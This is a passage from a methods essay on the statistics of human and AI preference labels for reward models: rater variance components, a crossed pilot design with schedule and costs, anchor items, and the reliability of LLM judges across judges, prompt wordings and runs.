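The argument for single labels assumes that errors differ from one item to the next, but a rater's tastes stay the same across items. If the value that raters place on a caveat varies with a standard deviation of one point, a staff of four leaves an error of about half a point in the reward model's average value for caveats, and a staff of 100 leaves a tenth of a point. These errors don't shrink if the same staff labels ten million pairs instead of ten thousand. A developer who labels each pair only once may therefore still need many raters.

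Evaluation has the same problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that follow each rater across items with analyses that treat the raters of each item as new people. On the DICES safety ratings, the best number of raters for one measure of error rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis followed each rater.

Adding raters can make results worse if the method has to estimate how reliable each one is. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that spreading a small total number of comparisons over more AI judges could worsen a ranking, because each judge supplied too little data. With many comparisons, more judges improved the ranking.

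Some errors are common to nearly all the labels in a dataset. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset and added 12 million preference pairs from public collections without checking them. The new model was no better than the first. When they filtered the pairs instead, performance kept improving as they added data, and reversing the labels on many of the rejected pairs improved it further.

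Random errors probably don't explain why the new pairs helped so little. Even if only 60 percent of the 12 million labels were right, they would carry roughly as much information as 12 million × (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 480,000 perfect labels, about six times the size of the dataset that supplied the first pairs. More likely, many labels shared the same mistakes or the model had little to learn from the new pairs. The researchers had reserved all the human-labeled pairs for an earlier stage, so this pool came from AI systems and other automatic sources.

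They also compared ways for people to check labels. The reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and other tools under a strict protocol. So a developer could gain more by giving one rater time to look up South Africa's president than by asking three raters to guess, and variance components would not reveal a mistake that all three share.

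The best balance between cheap and accurate labels can depend on the budget. When cheap labels cost one cent each, the lowest price in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), the best mixture for one training method was at least 90 percent cheap labels for budgets up to $1,025 but contained none at $4,097. At the larger budget, the developer could afford enough accurate labels, and more cheap ones would mostly have repeated the same errors.

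### A small crossed pilot

A developer can label most pairs once and use a small separate dataset to measure the components. For example, 12 raters could each judge 60 pairs in two formats, on two occasions per format. This dataset would have 60 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 2,880 labels, counting the two scores for a pair of responses as one label.

Raters would remember their scores if they rated and compared the same responses in one sitting, so the schedule below separates the formats by three days and the repeats by two weeks. Half the raters start with each format to keep the effect of practice separate from the effect of the format. The study of Chinese paintings could have confused the two.

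| Day | Six raters | Other six raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare | Rate |
| 4 | Rate | Compare |
| 15 | Compare | Rate |
| 18 | Rate | Compare |

At two minutes per label, each sitting takes two hours and the whole pilot takes 96. If raters cost $25 an hour, the pilot costs $2,400. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports paying subject experts $250 an hour, which would raise the cost to $24,000. Labeling 100,000 pairs once at the same speed would take 3,333 hours and cost about $83,000 at $25 an hour. The pilot would add 2.9 percent to the number of labels.

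Large crossed studies are possible. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people each judged all 400 pairs of answers, with the left-right order randomized. The study had no repeats, but asking everyone to judge 20 pairs again would have added only 5 percent to the work.

The pilot needs a few further precautions:

- **Order.** A random half of the comparisons should swap the responses on the second occasion, and the other half should keep their order.
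- **Known answers.** About ten pairs should have an answer that the developer has checked. They can expose mistakes that all the raters share, and help to set β for each format. If the estimates are uncertain, it is safer to choose a low β than a high one.
- **Memory.** New pairs mixed in with the repeats make the old ones harder to recognize. Asking raters afterward which pairs they remember gives a rough check, and a few repeats after only a day would show whether agreement is suspiciously high at short delays.
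- **Missing labels.** *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behavior. A similar loss would leave about 2,430 of the pilot's labels, so the analysis should use a method that can handle an incomplete grid.

With 720 repeated comparisons, the pilot would estimate how often raters make the same choice again, on average, to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if raters differ a lot. Each rater repeats only 60 comparisons, so the margin for an individual rater's rate is about 11 points. Twelve raters are too few to estimate the variance between raters precisely, and two occasions are too few to show how much one week typically differs from another.

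*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five AI models on four safety benchmarks with four kinds of supporting software. With so few levels of each factor, the estimated reliability of the models' ranking was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88. A developer should therefore use a pilot to choose between designs, not to promise a particular reliability. Solomon Messing, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that a small pilot of AI judges led to the same general advice as a full study eight times as large.

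It also helps to run the analysis on simulated labels that contain no rater differences, because a share of variance is hard to interpret until we know what the same calculation gives when the true effect is zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) makes this point about differences between measuring instruments.

#### Records and anchors in the main collection

The large collection should record who gave each label, when and in what order the labels were given, and which response appeared first. Adding identifiers later may be impossible. Wen and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their work that knowing which rater to ask could greatly improve predictions. They withdrew the result after finding that the three columns of votes in one dataset did not belong to the same three people throughout. Among conversations that did share three raters, rater identity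 made almost no difference. The datasets also lacked timestamps, so nobody could reconstruct the order of the votes.

Anchor items let the developer compare labels across raters and dates. If 100 raters each label 1,000 pairs, showing each rater 20 anchors twice would take up 4 percent of the labels. The anchors should look like ordinary pairs and include both easy and difficult choices. The developer can replace some anchors as raters start to recognize them, but should keep others throughout training to detect drift.

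The repeats also help identify raters who click at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that comparing preference labels with an expert's is inefficient, because a careful rater may not share the expert's preferences. Suppose careful people split 80 to 20 on each pair. A careful rater then agrees with a careful expert 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guesser. If careful raters repeat their own choices 90 percent of the time, about ten repeats are enough to pass 90 percent of them and 5 percent of guessers. Achieving the same pass rates with expert labels takes about 60 labels. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass the repeat test, so some checks against known answers are still necessary.

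### AI judges as raters

When an AI system gives the labels, repeated runs take the place of occasions, and the wording of the judge's instructions becomes another facet. If n<sub>j</sub> judges each use n<sub>v</sub> wordings and run n<sub>r</sub> times, the error variance for ranking responses is

σ²(ij)/n<sub>j</sub> + σ²(iv)/n<sub>v</sub> + σ²(ijv)/(n<sub>j</sub>n<sub>v</sub>) + σ²(run)/(n<sub>j</sub>n<sub>v</sub>n<sub>r</sub>),

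where i stands for the response, j for the judge and v for the wording. Suppose the response variance is 0.40 and the four error components are 0.25, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15. Running one judge with one wording 12 times gives a reliability of 0.46. For the same 12 runs, three judges with four wordings each give 0.76.

Data from one judge with one prompt wording can't show how much judges differ. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against lists of ten points. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it couldn't be used to measure the judge's accuracy. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed that it accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal this leniency if the judge is lenient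 every time.

#### A limit on reliability with one judge

Anand measured this limit for rankings of AI systems, using 350,000 AI judgements. Each judge has lasting preferences for some systems over others, so the reliability of a ranking by one judge can't exceed

σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)],

where s stands for the system, however many questions the systems answer. With scores from 0 to 5 on questions from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the limit was 0.60 across all nine judges. Leaving out three judges that a developer would have little reason to choose raised it to 0.80. The limit therefore depends on which judges the developer would accept.

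When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Judges from the same company were also more alike than judges from different companies, so several versions of one model may add few independent judgments.

Comparisons nearly removed the limit. When Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, the limit was 0.986, or 0.95 to 0.97 without the oldest models. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so each comparison has to appear in both orders.

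A single AI comparison may still be an unreliable reward label. Anand ranked systems by their results over many questions, so a judge's peculiar reaction to one answer averaged out. Differences between systems made up only 36 percent of the variance in the individual comparisons. A reward model trained on AI labels will also learn any preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for long answers.

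#### Hidden error in AI pipelines

In Messing's test on 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the overall result, while the choice of wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Across this test and another on political texts, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small, so the true uncertainty was roughly two to three times as large as reported using the usual method.

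Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each reduced the projected standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. A larger design with five wordings and eight runs per judge cost 120 times as much as the one-judge, one-wording design but reduced the error by only another 5 percent, so most of the money spent on repeated runs would have been wasted on this benchmark.

More items can make the error harder to notice. Messing simulated 95 percent confidence intervals for results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous chatbot answers. Intervals from one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000, they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78 percent of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording.

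The prompt wordings have to ask for the same thing. In a multiple-choice test, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they gave one. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3 to 70 percent. Messing removed the faulty prompt because averaging over it would have mixed a formatting mistake into the measurement.

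Ratings gained more from averaging than comparisons did. The table shows how often the AI judges agreed with the human vote in 4,676 Arena matches.

| Format | One judge, one wording | Three judges, five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Comparisons | 68.3% | 69.6% |

This only appears to conflict with Anand's result, because the two studies measured different things. Anand's judges agreed closely on which systems won comparisons, so adding judges would average away little disagreement. Averaged ratings can also record small differences in quality that a choice between two answers discards. A developer collecting one judgement per pair should probably ask for a comparison, while one collecting 15 should test ratings as well. Each match had only one human vote, so even a perfect judge of what most people prefer would sometimes disagree with that vote.
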